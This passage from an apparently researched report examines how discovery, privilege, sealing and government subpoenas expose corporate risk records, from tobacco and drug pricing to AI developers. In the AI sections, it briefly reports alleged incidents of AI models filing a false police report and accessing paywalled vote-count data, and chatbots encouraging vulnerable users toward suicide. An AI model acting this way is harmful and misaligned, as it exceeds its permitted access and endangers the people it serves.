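A company that withholds documents as privileged must list them in a privilege log, with each document's author, date, subject and the reason for withholding it. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only in phrases such as "scientific research". The state's lawyers worked out that about 40% of Reynolds's privilege claims, covering more than 19,000 documents, concerned research into smoking and health. In May 1997, Fitzpatrick found that some logs were still missing four months after document discovery should have ended, and gave the companies 30 days to supply them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

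The logs mattered because the industry had deliberately sent research through its lawyers. Its joint research body, the Council for Tobacco Research, ran "special projects" that lawyers selected. According to a document from Liggett, the smallest of the cigarette makers, a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it, and if he didn't, it became a "lawyers' special project", which the industry could later call privileged. Frank Colby, a Reynolds scientist who had written more than 2,500 reports, testified that his analyses of smoking and health were mostly "channeled through the lawyers".

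Minnesota argued that much of this material had never been privileged, and that the crime-fraud exception removed protection from the rest. Under this exception, a communication loses its privilege if the client was using the lawyer's help to commit or plan a crime or fraud. Advice about past wrongdoing stays protected. In Minnesota, the party seeking the documents had to make an initial showing of two things:

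- The communication furthered a crime or fraud.
- The communication was closely related to that crime or fraud.

The best proof of the fraud may be in the documents the company is withholding, so in *United States v. Zolin* (1989) the Supreme Court allowed judges to read disputed documents in private once the other side offers enough evidence for a reasonable person to suspect that the exception applies. Minnesota built its case from the logs and from documents the companies had already produced. It compared the industry's published 1954 promise to support independent research with internal memos, including one from 1970 in which a Philip Morris scientist wrote that the industry was interested in evidence against the claim that smoking causes disease.

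Fitzpatrick ruled in May 1997 that the state had made its initial showing. He estimated that a reviewer spending five minutes on each document would need 12,500 hours, or more than six working years, so he divided the documents into categories to be sampled. He left the sampling to Mark Gehan, a lawyer he had appointed in March as special master to act on his behalf. Gehan began with about 2,000 Liggett documents. Liggett had settled and given up its own privilege claims, but the other companies claimed privilege over the documents too. Gehan recommended releasing 834 of them. In February 1998 he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents from the main group, mostly on scientific research and public statements. Fitzpatrick agreed, and on 6 April the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release.

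The companies objected that they were losing privilege over documents that no judge had read. The objection was reasonable, because a sample can miss a genuine request for legal advice. But Gehan had told them in advance which documents he would sample and invited them to call witnesses. They called one in the first round, about two documents, and none in the second. He also released only about 17% of what they had withheld. Minnesota's Supreme Court called a line-by-line review impossible but expressly left open whether the category method was proper, which makes this famous case a weaker precedent for the method.

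### What the withheld documents added

Some of the 39,000 documents were plainly scientific. One was a 1955 Reynolds report titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", and nothing on its title page suggested that a lawyer had asked for it. In a memo, Reynolds's outside lawyers recorded the scientist Claude Teague's account that the legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey of cancer research. Teague believed that the general counsel had also advised staff to collect and destroy the copies. The memo is strong evidence because the lawyers wrote it to prepare the company's defence and had no reason to make Reynolds look worse, but it still reports one man's memory of events decades earlier.

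The documents can also mislead. A law firm's memo about Philip Morris suggests that the company closed its nicotine research programme in 1984 because of a damaging legal analysis. But the memo dates the closure to the spring and the letter containing the analysis to July, so the letter can't have influenced the decision. Earlier advice may have done so, but the law firm admitted that it had found no document giving the reasons for the closure.

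The closure of Reynolds's animal laboratory, the "mouse house", is better documented. The company dismissed 26 scientists in 1970, after smoke tests on mice had produced signs of emphysema, and later said it did so for business reasons. A BAT memo from the time linked the closure to a tacit agreement among American companies not to do biological research in-house. Gehan found that the state had fairly raised the inference of such an agreement and that the companies had not rebutted it. He made that finding to rule on privilege, not to decide whether the companies had broken the law.

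### Trial, settlement and the archive

Lawyers can show documents at trial that the public would never otherwise see. McCallum (1998), in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, described Michael Ciresi, the state's lead lawyer, introducing one company memo after another while the defence was supposed to be presenting its case. In one memo, Reynolds scientist Murray Senkus discussed removing or "invalidating" research reports so that the company could defend itself against lawsuits. Ciresi and colleagues treat it as evidence of a systematic effort to cleanse the files. The memo proves that someone offered to purge the files, but not that anyone did. The Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* noted that nothing shown in court that day suggested the companies had actually removed reports for that purpose. Senkus also wrote in the memo that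 Reynolds invalidated about 15 reports a year for reasons such as errors in interpreting data.

The companies settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The trial had produced millions of pages of evidence, but it ended without a finding on the main claims.

A settlement often requires the plaintiff to return or destroy the documents it has obtained. Minnesota's settlement instead kept open the two depositories created for the case, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford, England, for the BAT group. Anyone could then read the documents and check what the state's lawyers had chosen to quote.

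That November, 46 states and the largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the American companies to put their litigation documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, which already held the leaked Brown and Williamson papers, built these releases into an archive that now has more than 19 million documents. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections* include a separate set that Minnesota's lawyers selected as incriminating. That set is a convenient place to start but as selective as the one Williams copied.

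Even the full archive's contents depend on which companies were sued. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail* notes that the American states never sued Rothmans International, because it had no significant cigarette manufacturing interests in the United States. Rothmans' papers are in the depositories only if it sent them to a company that the states did sue. A lack of damning Rothmans memos is therefore not evidence that Rothmans behaved better.

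### What Judge Kessler found

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime that also covers patterns of fraud. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), after a long trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found in a 1,683-page opinion that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. She also found that they had falsely denied manipulating nicotine levels and marketing to young people, promoted "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and suppressed and destroyed information. She found that lawyers had played a central part throughout.

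Kessler heard the companies' witnesses and explanations before reaching these conclusions, and an appeals court upheld her finding of liability in 2009. Her opinion is a much better source for the claim that the cigarette companies committed fraud than Minnesota's complaint or any single memo. An earlier appeals ruling had barred the government from recovering past profits. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and keep disclosing their litigation documents.

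### When a company destroys the documents

Discovery can't recover documents that a company has already destroyed. Minutes of a 1986 BAT meeting, which emerged in Minnesota, recorded that the chairman did not want the company to appear to have adopted a destruction policy only once litigation had become a real possibility. Those present agreed on a "spring clean" of loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

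Rolah McCabe, an Australian with lung cancer, sued BAT's Australian subsidiary in 2001. Justice Geoffrey Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria found in March 2002 that, after an earlier smoker's case ended in 1998, the company had destroyed thousands of documents to keep them from future plaintiffs. He ruled that McCabe could no longer have a fair trial and struck out the company's defence. A jury then awarded her A$700,000.

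The state's Court of Appeal overturned this decision in December 2002, shortly after McCabe's death. It rejected some of Eames's main factual findings and held that a company may destroy documents before anyone sues, unless doing so is contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. People who cite the case as proof of unlawful destruction often leave out the appeal. In 2006 Victoria made it a crime to destroy a document that is reasonably likely to be needed as evidence, if the intent is to keep it out of court. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

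American courts generally require a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Frontier developers already face enough suits that this duty probably covers many of their safety records. A lawyer or investigator should ask early how long a developer keeps staff chat messages, test transcripts and earlier drafts of risk reports, and whether it has suspended automatic deletion.

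### When a court seals the documents

A judge can order a company to hand over its files in a lawsuit and still issue a protective order that keeps the public from reading them. Federal courts require "good cause" for a protective order, but the two sides often agree on a blanket order that lets each mark its own documents confidential, and the judge signs it without reading the documents.

The Zyprexa case shows what can happen to people who break such an order. In December 2006 the *New York Times* reported that internal documents showed Eli Lilly playing down the links between Zyprexa, its best-selling schizophrenia drug, and weight gain and high blood sugar. Lilly denied this and said the documents gave a misleading picture. A protective order covered the documents, which came from a federal lawsuit in Brooklyn. David Egilman, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, had given them to James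 Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer who had subpoenaed them in an unrelated case. Gottstein passed them to the newspaper and others.

Judge Jack Weinstein ruled in February 2007 that the men had schemed to evade the order. He told Gottstein, Egilman and several other recipients to return the documents and stop spreading them, but he did not try to restrain the newspaper, and he refused to extend the injunction to websites. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle its claims against him. Weinstein unsealed many of the documents in a related case in 2008, which suggests that much of the secrecy was unnecessary. Lilly pleaded guilty in 2009 to promoting the drug for unapproved uses and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. That plea doesn't establish that the company concealed side effects.

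For its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of product-defect cases in federal courts over 20 years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them, and gave no reason in 85% of the cases where they did so. Without a reason, outsiders cannot tell whether an order protects a trade secret, such as a chemical formula, or conceals evidence of deaths. The count covers only very large cases and does not show that every sealed document was damning.

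### The case for confidential discovery

Discovery forces people to hand over private material that may have nothing to do with the eventual trial. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), when it upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing a religious group's donor lists, which the newspaper had obtained only because the group was suing it. AI cases raise the same concern on a larger scale. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to give its opponents 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which few users would want published.

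Confidentiality also speeds up cases. A company that expects everything it hands over to reach the press will fight over every page, and a plaintiff with little money may run out of it before the fight ends. Companies can also object, as Lilly did, that opponents release the worst sentences without their context. Frontier developers can also make the security argument they use against leaks.

These are good reasons for letting the two sides exchange documents in confidence, but much weaker ones for keeping evidence secret after a party has used it in court. A judge can sign a blanket confidentiality order at the start and still require a specific reason for each document that a party later wants sealed. Redactions can remove names, formulas and attack methods but leave the company's estimate of the danger readable. Texas has presumed since 1990 that court records are open, and its rule extends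 to some unfiled discovery material about public health and safety. Florida forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard. Secrecy can also slow litigation overall, since each new plaintiff has to find the same documents again. In the tobacco cases, confidentiality orders stopped smokers' lawyers from sharing what they found.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has exposed more about an AI developer's leadership than any other AI lawsuit, though it was not mainly about safety. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its non-profit mission. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping its non-profit structure, according to a Reuters report listed in Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026).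 She let the case go to a jury trial without deciding whether Musk was right.

The claims concerned promises and corporate control, so the exhibits did too, and the safety evidence came mostly from former insiders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning outside court) that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said much of the material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

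According to press accounts of the trial, Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 to users in India before the board had reviewed it. Journalists had already reported both episodes, so the trial mainly added accounts given under oath by witnesses whom OpenAI's lawyers could question.

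Both episodes concern whether OpenAI followed its own review process, not its internal estimates of how dangerous a model was. They could still reveal a gap if the company was telling the public at the time that every model went through that process.

In May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not address the safety testimony, so the case does not settle whether OpenAI bypassed its safety board.

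### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Families of people who died or became ill after long conversations with chatbots are filing more lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more product-liability suits followed three months later, which Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) described as the possible start of mass litigation over psychological harm. The Raines alleged that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into a week and that its systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help, and filed the full conversations under seal.

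The most vivid evidence in the families' complaints is the conversations, which show what a chatbot told a user but not what the company knew about the danger when it released the product. To establish that, the plaintiffs need test results, incident counts and records of release decisions from discovery. Some cases end before such material becomes public. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

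State governments have more money than private plaintiffs and less reason to accept a private settlement. New Mexico's suit against Meta, mainly about children's safety on its social networks, produced internal messages about the company's chatbots that became public in January 2026. In one message, from early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to romantic chatbots that played minors for adult users. According to a February 2024 meeting summary, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a less restrictive policy than staff had proposed. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

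Unlike the leaked Meta chatbot policy of 2025, these exhibits record a warning, its date and a senior response. An investigator would still have to compare them with Meta's public statements. A jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, but the verdict covered claims about its social networks, not its chatbots.

Florida's suit against OpenAI more directly concerns a gap between what a company knew and what it told the public. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety while knowing its dangers, and that the chatbot aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. These allegations remain unproven. If the case reaches discovery in a Florida court, the state's ban on concealing public hazards could make safety evidence harder to seal than it would be in most other states.

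### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building systems that improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence. No defendant had responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

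The plaintiffs allege that the companies cannot reliably control their models, do not fully understand them and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They cite recent incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. These two appear to match incidents that Anthropic had described without naming the organisations.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that AI companies' alarming public statements are true, whereas most complaints about corporate deception contrast reassuring public statements with alarming private ones. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, two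 days before the suit, that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The sources in its opening pages are news stories, blog posts, company publications and a securities filing, none of which a company had kept secret.

Public warnings are useful evidence because nobody has to authenticate a leak or defeat a privilege claim, and a company that has announced a danger can hardly deny knowing about it. But several of the quotations are old or general. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so neither was assessing a model now in use. Only internal test results and release decisions could show what each company believed about a particular system on a particular date.

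Discovery could reveal those records, but they might not help the plaintiffs. Internal risk estimates could be higher than the public ones, about the same, or lower if executives have exaggerated the danger to make their products seem powerful. The suit could also discourage candour, because company lawyers who see public warnings become the main evidence in a case may advise executives to say less, much as tobacco companies' lawyers did with company scientists. However, a company selling shares to the public must disclose its material risks, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted its warning to investors.

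The case first has to survive dismissal. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat. A judge may also doubt that a court, rather than a legislature, should halt an industry over harm that mostly has not happened yet. Lawyers were sceptical about such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs should ask at the outset for an order that requires reasons before anyone seals safety evidence, because a blanket order that both sides have accepted is much harder to undo later.

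## Government investigations: subpoenas, committees and supervisors

A government can often demand a company's files before deciding whether anyone broke the law, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to convince a judge first that its claim is plausible. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that a federal agency may investigate because it suspects a violation or because it wants assurance that there is none. An inquiry can therefore begin with a startling price or an accident, without a leak or a whistleblower. But how much the public sees of the documents depends on which officials receive them.

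### How officials get documents

Most inquiries begin with a letter asking for documents. The company doesn't have to answer, but it usually hands something over because it can expect a subpoena if it ignores a committee chair. Some companies ask for a "friendly" subpoena, because a legal order can release them from promises of confidentiality to business partners. The federal law against false statements covers answers given in investigations that a congressional committee has authorised, but probably not answers to letters that individual members send on their own.

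A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to change the law, but the committee doesn't have to suspect a crime. Courts almost never block one in advance. Committees maintain that attorney-client privilege does not bind them, although they often respect it, so Congress may obtain documents that a company could withhold from a court.

Enforcing a subpoena can take far longer than issuing it. Backpage, a website that carried adverts for sex, told the public that it screened them to stop child trafficking. In October 2015 the Senate subcommittee that had investigated JPMorgan subpoenaed the company's internal records. The chief executive refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to hand over the documents in August 2016. In January 2017, 15 months after issuing the subpoena, the subcommittee reported that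 Backpage had been deleting words such as "teenage" from adverts before publishing them.

A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena, but an agency or attorney general issues it before any lawsuit. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and the company can ask a court to narrow it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can also order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing.

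Bank supervisors rarely need these tools because their examiners work with large banks all year and can routinely ask for their models, board papers and risk reports. This gives governments their widest access to companies' internal risk assessments, but the public learns the least from it.

### Who decides what the public sees

A congressional committee decides for itself what to publish. The Constitution protects members and their aides from lawsuits over what they put in a hearing record or committee report, so a company can't sue them for printing a trade secret there. The majority party controls most of the staff, chooses the documents and writes the main report. The minority can publish a reply, but it has fewer staff to read the files.

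Agencies and attorneys general have less freedom to publish what they obtain. California, for example, makes it a crime for an official to reveal private business information obtained through an investigative subpoena, except in court and a few other settings. Documents from such inquiries therefore tend to become public through a complaint or a settlement, if at all. A bank examiner's findings belong to the supervisor, and the bank may not publish them without permission.

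### Gilead and the price of Sovaldi

Gilead Sciences launched Sovaldi, a pill that cures most cases of the liver infection hepatitis C, at the end of 2013. In July 2014 Ron Wyden, the Democrat then chairing the Senate Finance Committee, and Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican member, wrote to Gilead asking how it had set the price of $84,000 a course. Healio's *Harvoni Price ‘Maximizes’ Revenue, U.S. Senate Committee Investigation Concludes* (2016) reports that their staff spent 18 months reviewing 20,000 pages of company documents, collecting data from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, and interviewing health care experts. Republicans took control of the Senate halfway through, but the inquiry continued, probably because it had a leader from each party.

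Gilead spent eight months choosing the drug's price. Its pricing team compared possible prices against what it called "softer issues". The Senate Finance Committee reproduced a slide on these issues in its report, so readers can check the summary against the original. The team estimated how likely each price was to provoke protests from patient groups, lead medical societies to add a cost warning to their recommendations, lose the support of influential doctors, or prompt congressional hearings or letters. It concluded that $80,000 to $85,000 would cause an outcry among insurers and advocates but let Gilead capture the drug's value without going so high that restrictions on patients became uncomfortable.

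The Senate Finance Committee found that Gilead's main aim for Sovaldi was to win the largest market share at the highest price for the longest time. The company's own analysis showed that a lower price would allow more patients to be treated. Gilead also intended Sovaldi's price to raise the minimum price for later drugs, including its own follow-on pill, Harvoni, which it launched at more than $94,000. Gilead had paid more than $11 billion for the company that discovered Sovaldi, but that was not a key consideration in setting the price.

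At least 27 state Medicaid programmes limited Sovaldi to the sickest patients because of its cost, and Medicaid treated only 2.4% of enrollees believed to have hepatitis C in 2014. Oklahoma spent about $18 million on 220 people, or roughly $82,000 each. At that rate, treating the more than 700,000 enrollees still waiting would have cost over $57 billion. When Medicaid programmes asked for a lower price, Gilead offered about 10% off if they dropped all restrictions, which would have committed them to paying for far more patients.

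At the press conference, Wyden went further than his own report, saying Gilead "knew that the prices would put treatment out of reach for millions of Americans". The report says that Gilead underestimated the reaction to its price, the restrictions that would follow, how many people would receive treatment and what this would cost insurers. The documents show that Gilead knew a lower price would reach more patients and chose the higher one for revenue, but not that it foresaw how severely the states would ration the drug. Its slide suggests that it was trying to stay below the price that would lead to such rationing.

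### Ten companies and 1.5 million pages

The House Oversight Committee's inquiry was much larger and more partisan. Its Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, opened it in January 2019, and Carolyn Maloney took over after his death that October. The committee first asked the companies for information, but in September 2020 Maloney announced that she would subpoena AbbVie, the maker of the arthritis drug Humira, because it had not handed over enough. The committee's *Drug Pricing Investigation* (2021) draws on more than 1.5 million pages from ten companies that sold 12 drugs. The committee also held five hearings and issued eight interim reports.

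The companies had raised the prices of the 12 drugs more than 250 times, and the median increase since launch was almost 500%. The median is the right figure here because one drug would pull the simple average up to about 8,800%. The price of that drug, H.P. Acthar Gel, a hormone injection for rare conditions such as infantile spasms, was more than 100,000% above its launch level, mostly because of increases before Mallinckrodt acquired it.

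Internal documents showed that executives set prices to meet revenue targets and raised them faster when cheaper generic versions were about to arrive. All ten companies tied part of executives' bonuses to revenue and other financial goals. At least two companies' executives would have missed their bonuses without the price rises. Mark Alles, the former chief executive of Celgene, received more than $500,000 over two years solely because of higher prices for the cancer drug Revlimid.

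The amount the ten companies paid their top executives does not explain high drug prices. It totaled $2.2 billion from 2016 to 2020, or about $450 million a year, while the 12 drugs alone earned $38.5 billion in the United States in 2019. Eliminating that pay would have lowered the drugs' prices by little more than 1%. The bonus rules are the more important finding, because they gave the people who set prices a personal reason to raise them.

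The industry has long defended high prices as the cost of finding new drugs. The committee replied that the 14 largest companies had spent $577 billion on share buybacks and dividends over five years, and $521 billion on research. They could therefore have charged less without cutting the research they were then doing, but lower prices could still reduce future research, because investors put money into risky drugs partly for those returns. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, expected the price controls then under debate to reduce the number of new drugs over 30 years by about ten, out of some 1,300, so the industry's argument is partly true but overstated.

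### Internal and public reasons for two prices

In 2014 Celgene's sales were running below plan, and Alles, then a senior executive, was considering an extra price increase for Revlimid. He wrote that he had to consider "every legitimate opportunity" to improve the first quarter's results, according to one of the committee's interim reports. When he testified in September 2020, he attributed the company's pricing to broader principles. The table compares this case with Gilead's.

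| Drug | Reason in the internal record | Reason given publicly | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovaldi (Gilead) | Largest market share at the highest price for the longest time, and a high baseline for Harvoni | In line with the cost of earlier treatments, with as few restrictions on patients as possible | Omission of the revenue goal |
| Revlimid (Celgene) | Meeting quarterly and annual revenue targets | The drug's value to patients, the search for new medicines and the company's need for financial flexibility | Different stated reason for at least one increase |

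Gilead's two reasons for its prices are compatible. Gilead could see from the price of earlier treatments how much insurers were used to paying, and a seller that wants the most revenue will naturally start from that figure. Fortune (2015) reported the senators' complaint that the prices did not reflect the cost of research and development, but Gilead's reply to the report cited the drug's benefits and the savings from curing people rather than that cost. Anyone claiming that the documents prove Gilead lied about research costs would need a statement in which it gave those costs as the reason.

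Celgene's case is stronger because the email concerned one price rise in a specific quarter, and sales falling behind plan had not changed the drug's value to patients. But Alles's testimony did not wholly conceal the motive, since "financial flexibility" is a euphemism for more money. Celgene's statements to doctors and insurers when it raised the price in 2014 would be better evidence than testimony from six years later.

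### The industry's reply

Gilead told Healio that it had been cooperative and transparent with the senators and "respectfully" disagreed with their conclusions. It said its treatments cured more people than the older ones and, after rebates, cost less. The cost claim was probably true by the end of 2015, when industry sources put the discounts at about 40%, which would bring Sovaldi's price down to roughly $50,000. But the large discounts came after AbbVie had launched a rival drug and signed a deal with Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits for insurers. They show how competition affected the price in 2015, but are weak evidence of what Gilead intended in 2013.

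The House report drew a sharper response. PhRMA, the industry's trade group, called it "misleading" and said it ignored abuses by insurers and middlemen, according to 340B Report's *House Committee Releases Report With 340B Implications*. The committee's Republicans published their own short report blaming pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate rebates for insurers. Two senior Republicans had written to the companies in April 2019 to warn that Cummings might release their confidential information to drive down their share prices.

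The committee obtained unpublished data showing that net prices, which are what manufacturers keep after rebates, rose year after year for nearly all the drugs. This is evidence against the companies' frequent claim that list prices rise because they have to pay middlemen larger rebates, since net prices would then have stayed flat. For insulin, however, the committee concedes in a footnote to its report that growing rebates had stabilised net prices since the mid-2010s, so middlemen do explain a good part of the later rises in its list price.

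Selective quotation is harder to rule out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that the Democratic majority wrote the 269-page report. Even if its staff had drawn on five pages of documents for every page they wrote, they would have used less than 0.1% of the files, so they certainly chose what to include. Their purpose was also clear, since Maloney's covering letter said the evidence "overwhelmingly" supported a bill her party was trying to pass. Some of the material is also weak. For example, a Pfizer presentation that attributed growth to "price increases in the U.S." was only a draft.

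Much of the report, however, relies on evidence such as dozens of price rises, a bonus formula and a table of net prices, which can't be taken out of context the way a quoted sentence can. The companies also held the complete files and were free to publish the missing context. If a company complains of selective quotation but doesn't release the rest of the document, readers have little reason to believe it, unless the rest contains real trade secrets.

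The committee's choice of drugs is more open to criticism than its choice of quotations. It picked drugs that were among the costliest to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or had the largest price increases, then described practices that "cut across the industry". A sample selected this way would show high prices and steep increases even if most drugs had neither, so the findings are good evidence about these ten companies but poor evidence about the typical drug.

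### Silicon Valley Bank and the evidence supervisors kept

The drug inquiries ended in public reports because the investigators wanted publicity. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also held evidence of a gap, but they were not allowed to publish it.

The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this danger by the economic value of its equity, meaning the present value of what it owned minus the present value of what it owed. If A is the value of its assets, L the value of its deposits, and D the duration of each (roughly, how many per cent its value falls when rates rise by one percentage point), then:

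Loss of equity value ≈ (D_A × A − D_L × L) × rise in rates

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of 4 and owes $184 billion in deposits, leaving equity of $16 billion. A one-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the assets by 4%, or $8 billion. If the deposits have a duration of 2, their present value falls by about $3.7 billion, so the bank loses $4.3 billion, or 27% of its equity. If its analysts then assume that depositors will stay longer and raise the duration of deposits to 3, the estimated loss falls to $2.5 billion, or 16% of equity, even though the bank has sold no bonds.

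Silicon Valley Bank made a similar change in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits and its measured risk fell. An internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 had recorded that the bank was in breach of its own limits on this measure. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve judged the new assumption poorly supported. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that the bank had altered its assumptions to make the measured risks look smaller, instead of "fully addressing the underlying risks". JPMorgan had also changed how it measured risk, but its version contained a spreadsheet error as well.

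When interest rates rose during 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to leave. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, but the state closed the bank that morning. Supervisors had known about the breach for about a year. They had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, roughly three times as many as at similar banks, and were planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk when it failed. The review's *Key Takeaways* admit that the Federal Reserve "did not appreciate the seriousness" of the deficiencies. Confidentiality was therefore only part of the failure, though it kept depositors and investors from seeing the warnings and pressing supervisors to act on them.

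The bank's accounts for 2022 showed losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire equity, on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. But outsiders could not see that the bank had broken its own limits and then changed the assumption behind the measure. Knowing this would have helped them judge the managers as well as the bonds.

There are good reasons to keep such findings secret. A published criticism could start a run on a bank that was about to fix the fault, and managers may speak more freely to an examiner who can't repeat what they say. But secrecy also postpones the consequences while losses grow, and it hides the supervisor's own mistakes. The Federal Reserve released its review and a large set of normally confidential papers seven weeks after the failure, too late to help depositors decide where to keep their money.

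A company's claim that "our regulators are fully informed" may therefore be true even if its customers are relying on a misleading account. Readers of such a claim should ask which regulator the company means, what that regulator received, and whether it has the power to publish. The confidential risk summaries that frontier developers send to California under SB 53 also inform the government without informing the public.

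### Who can demand documents from AI developers

No US law gives an agency the kind of ongoing access to frontier developers that bank examiners have to banks. But several authorities can demand documents for particular purposes, and some have done so. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Authority | Power over documents | Known actions |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Letters from House Democrats to OpenAI and Anthropic, August and October 2026 |
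| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and civil investigative demands, mostly under consumer law | California's subpoena to OpenAI; Texas's demands to Meta and Character.AI, 2025 |
| FTC | Civil investigative demands and orders for industry studies | Demand to OpenAI, 2023; orders to seven chatbot companies, 2025 |
| SEC | Subpoenas in investigations of possible securities violations | Reported inquiry into OpenAI's statements to investors, 2024 |
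| EU AI Office | Requests for documents and access to models, backed by fines | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 |

The California subpoena is the most directly relevant to safety. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that it followed a series of incidents. The attorney general enforces SB 53, so the office can compare what OpenAI wrote internally about those incidents with what the law required it to report. METR and Redwood Research reviewed one of that year's incidents at the company's invitation, but they could not compel it to disclose anything. Because of California's secrecy rule, the public may see little of what OpenAI hands over unless the state sues.

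In 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Their answers should contain the internal assessments that families have been trying to get through lawsuits, though the agency may publish only a summary without company names. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI, which was partly about false statements ChatGPT had made about people, became public only because someone leaked it to the *Washington Post*. Agencies seldom announce that they have opened an inquiry and almost never announce that they have closed one, so outsiders can't infer from a long silence whether the FTC or the SEC found a problem.

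The EU AI Office has the clearest legal power over the models themselves. It can require a developer to supply technical documents, test a model through its normal interface or source code, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incorrect or misleading information is itself an offence. However, the office must protect trade secrets, so it will not routinely publish what it receives. The AI Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it is unclear whether the office could demand files on a model that a developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

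### Letters in 2026, possible subpoenas in 2027

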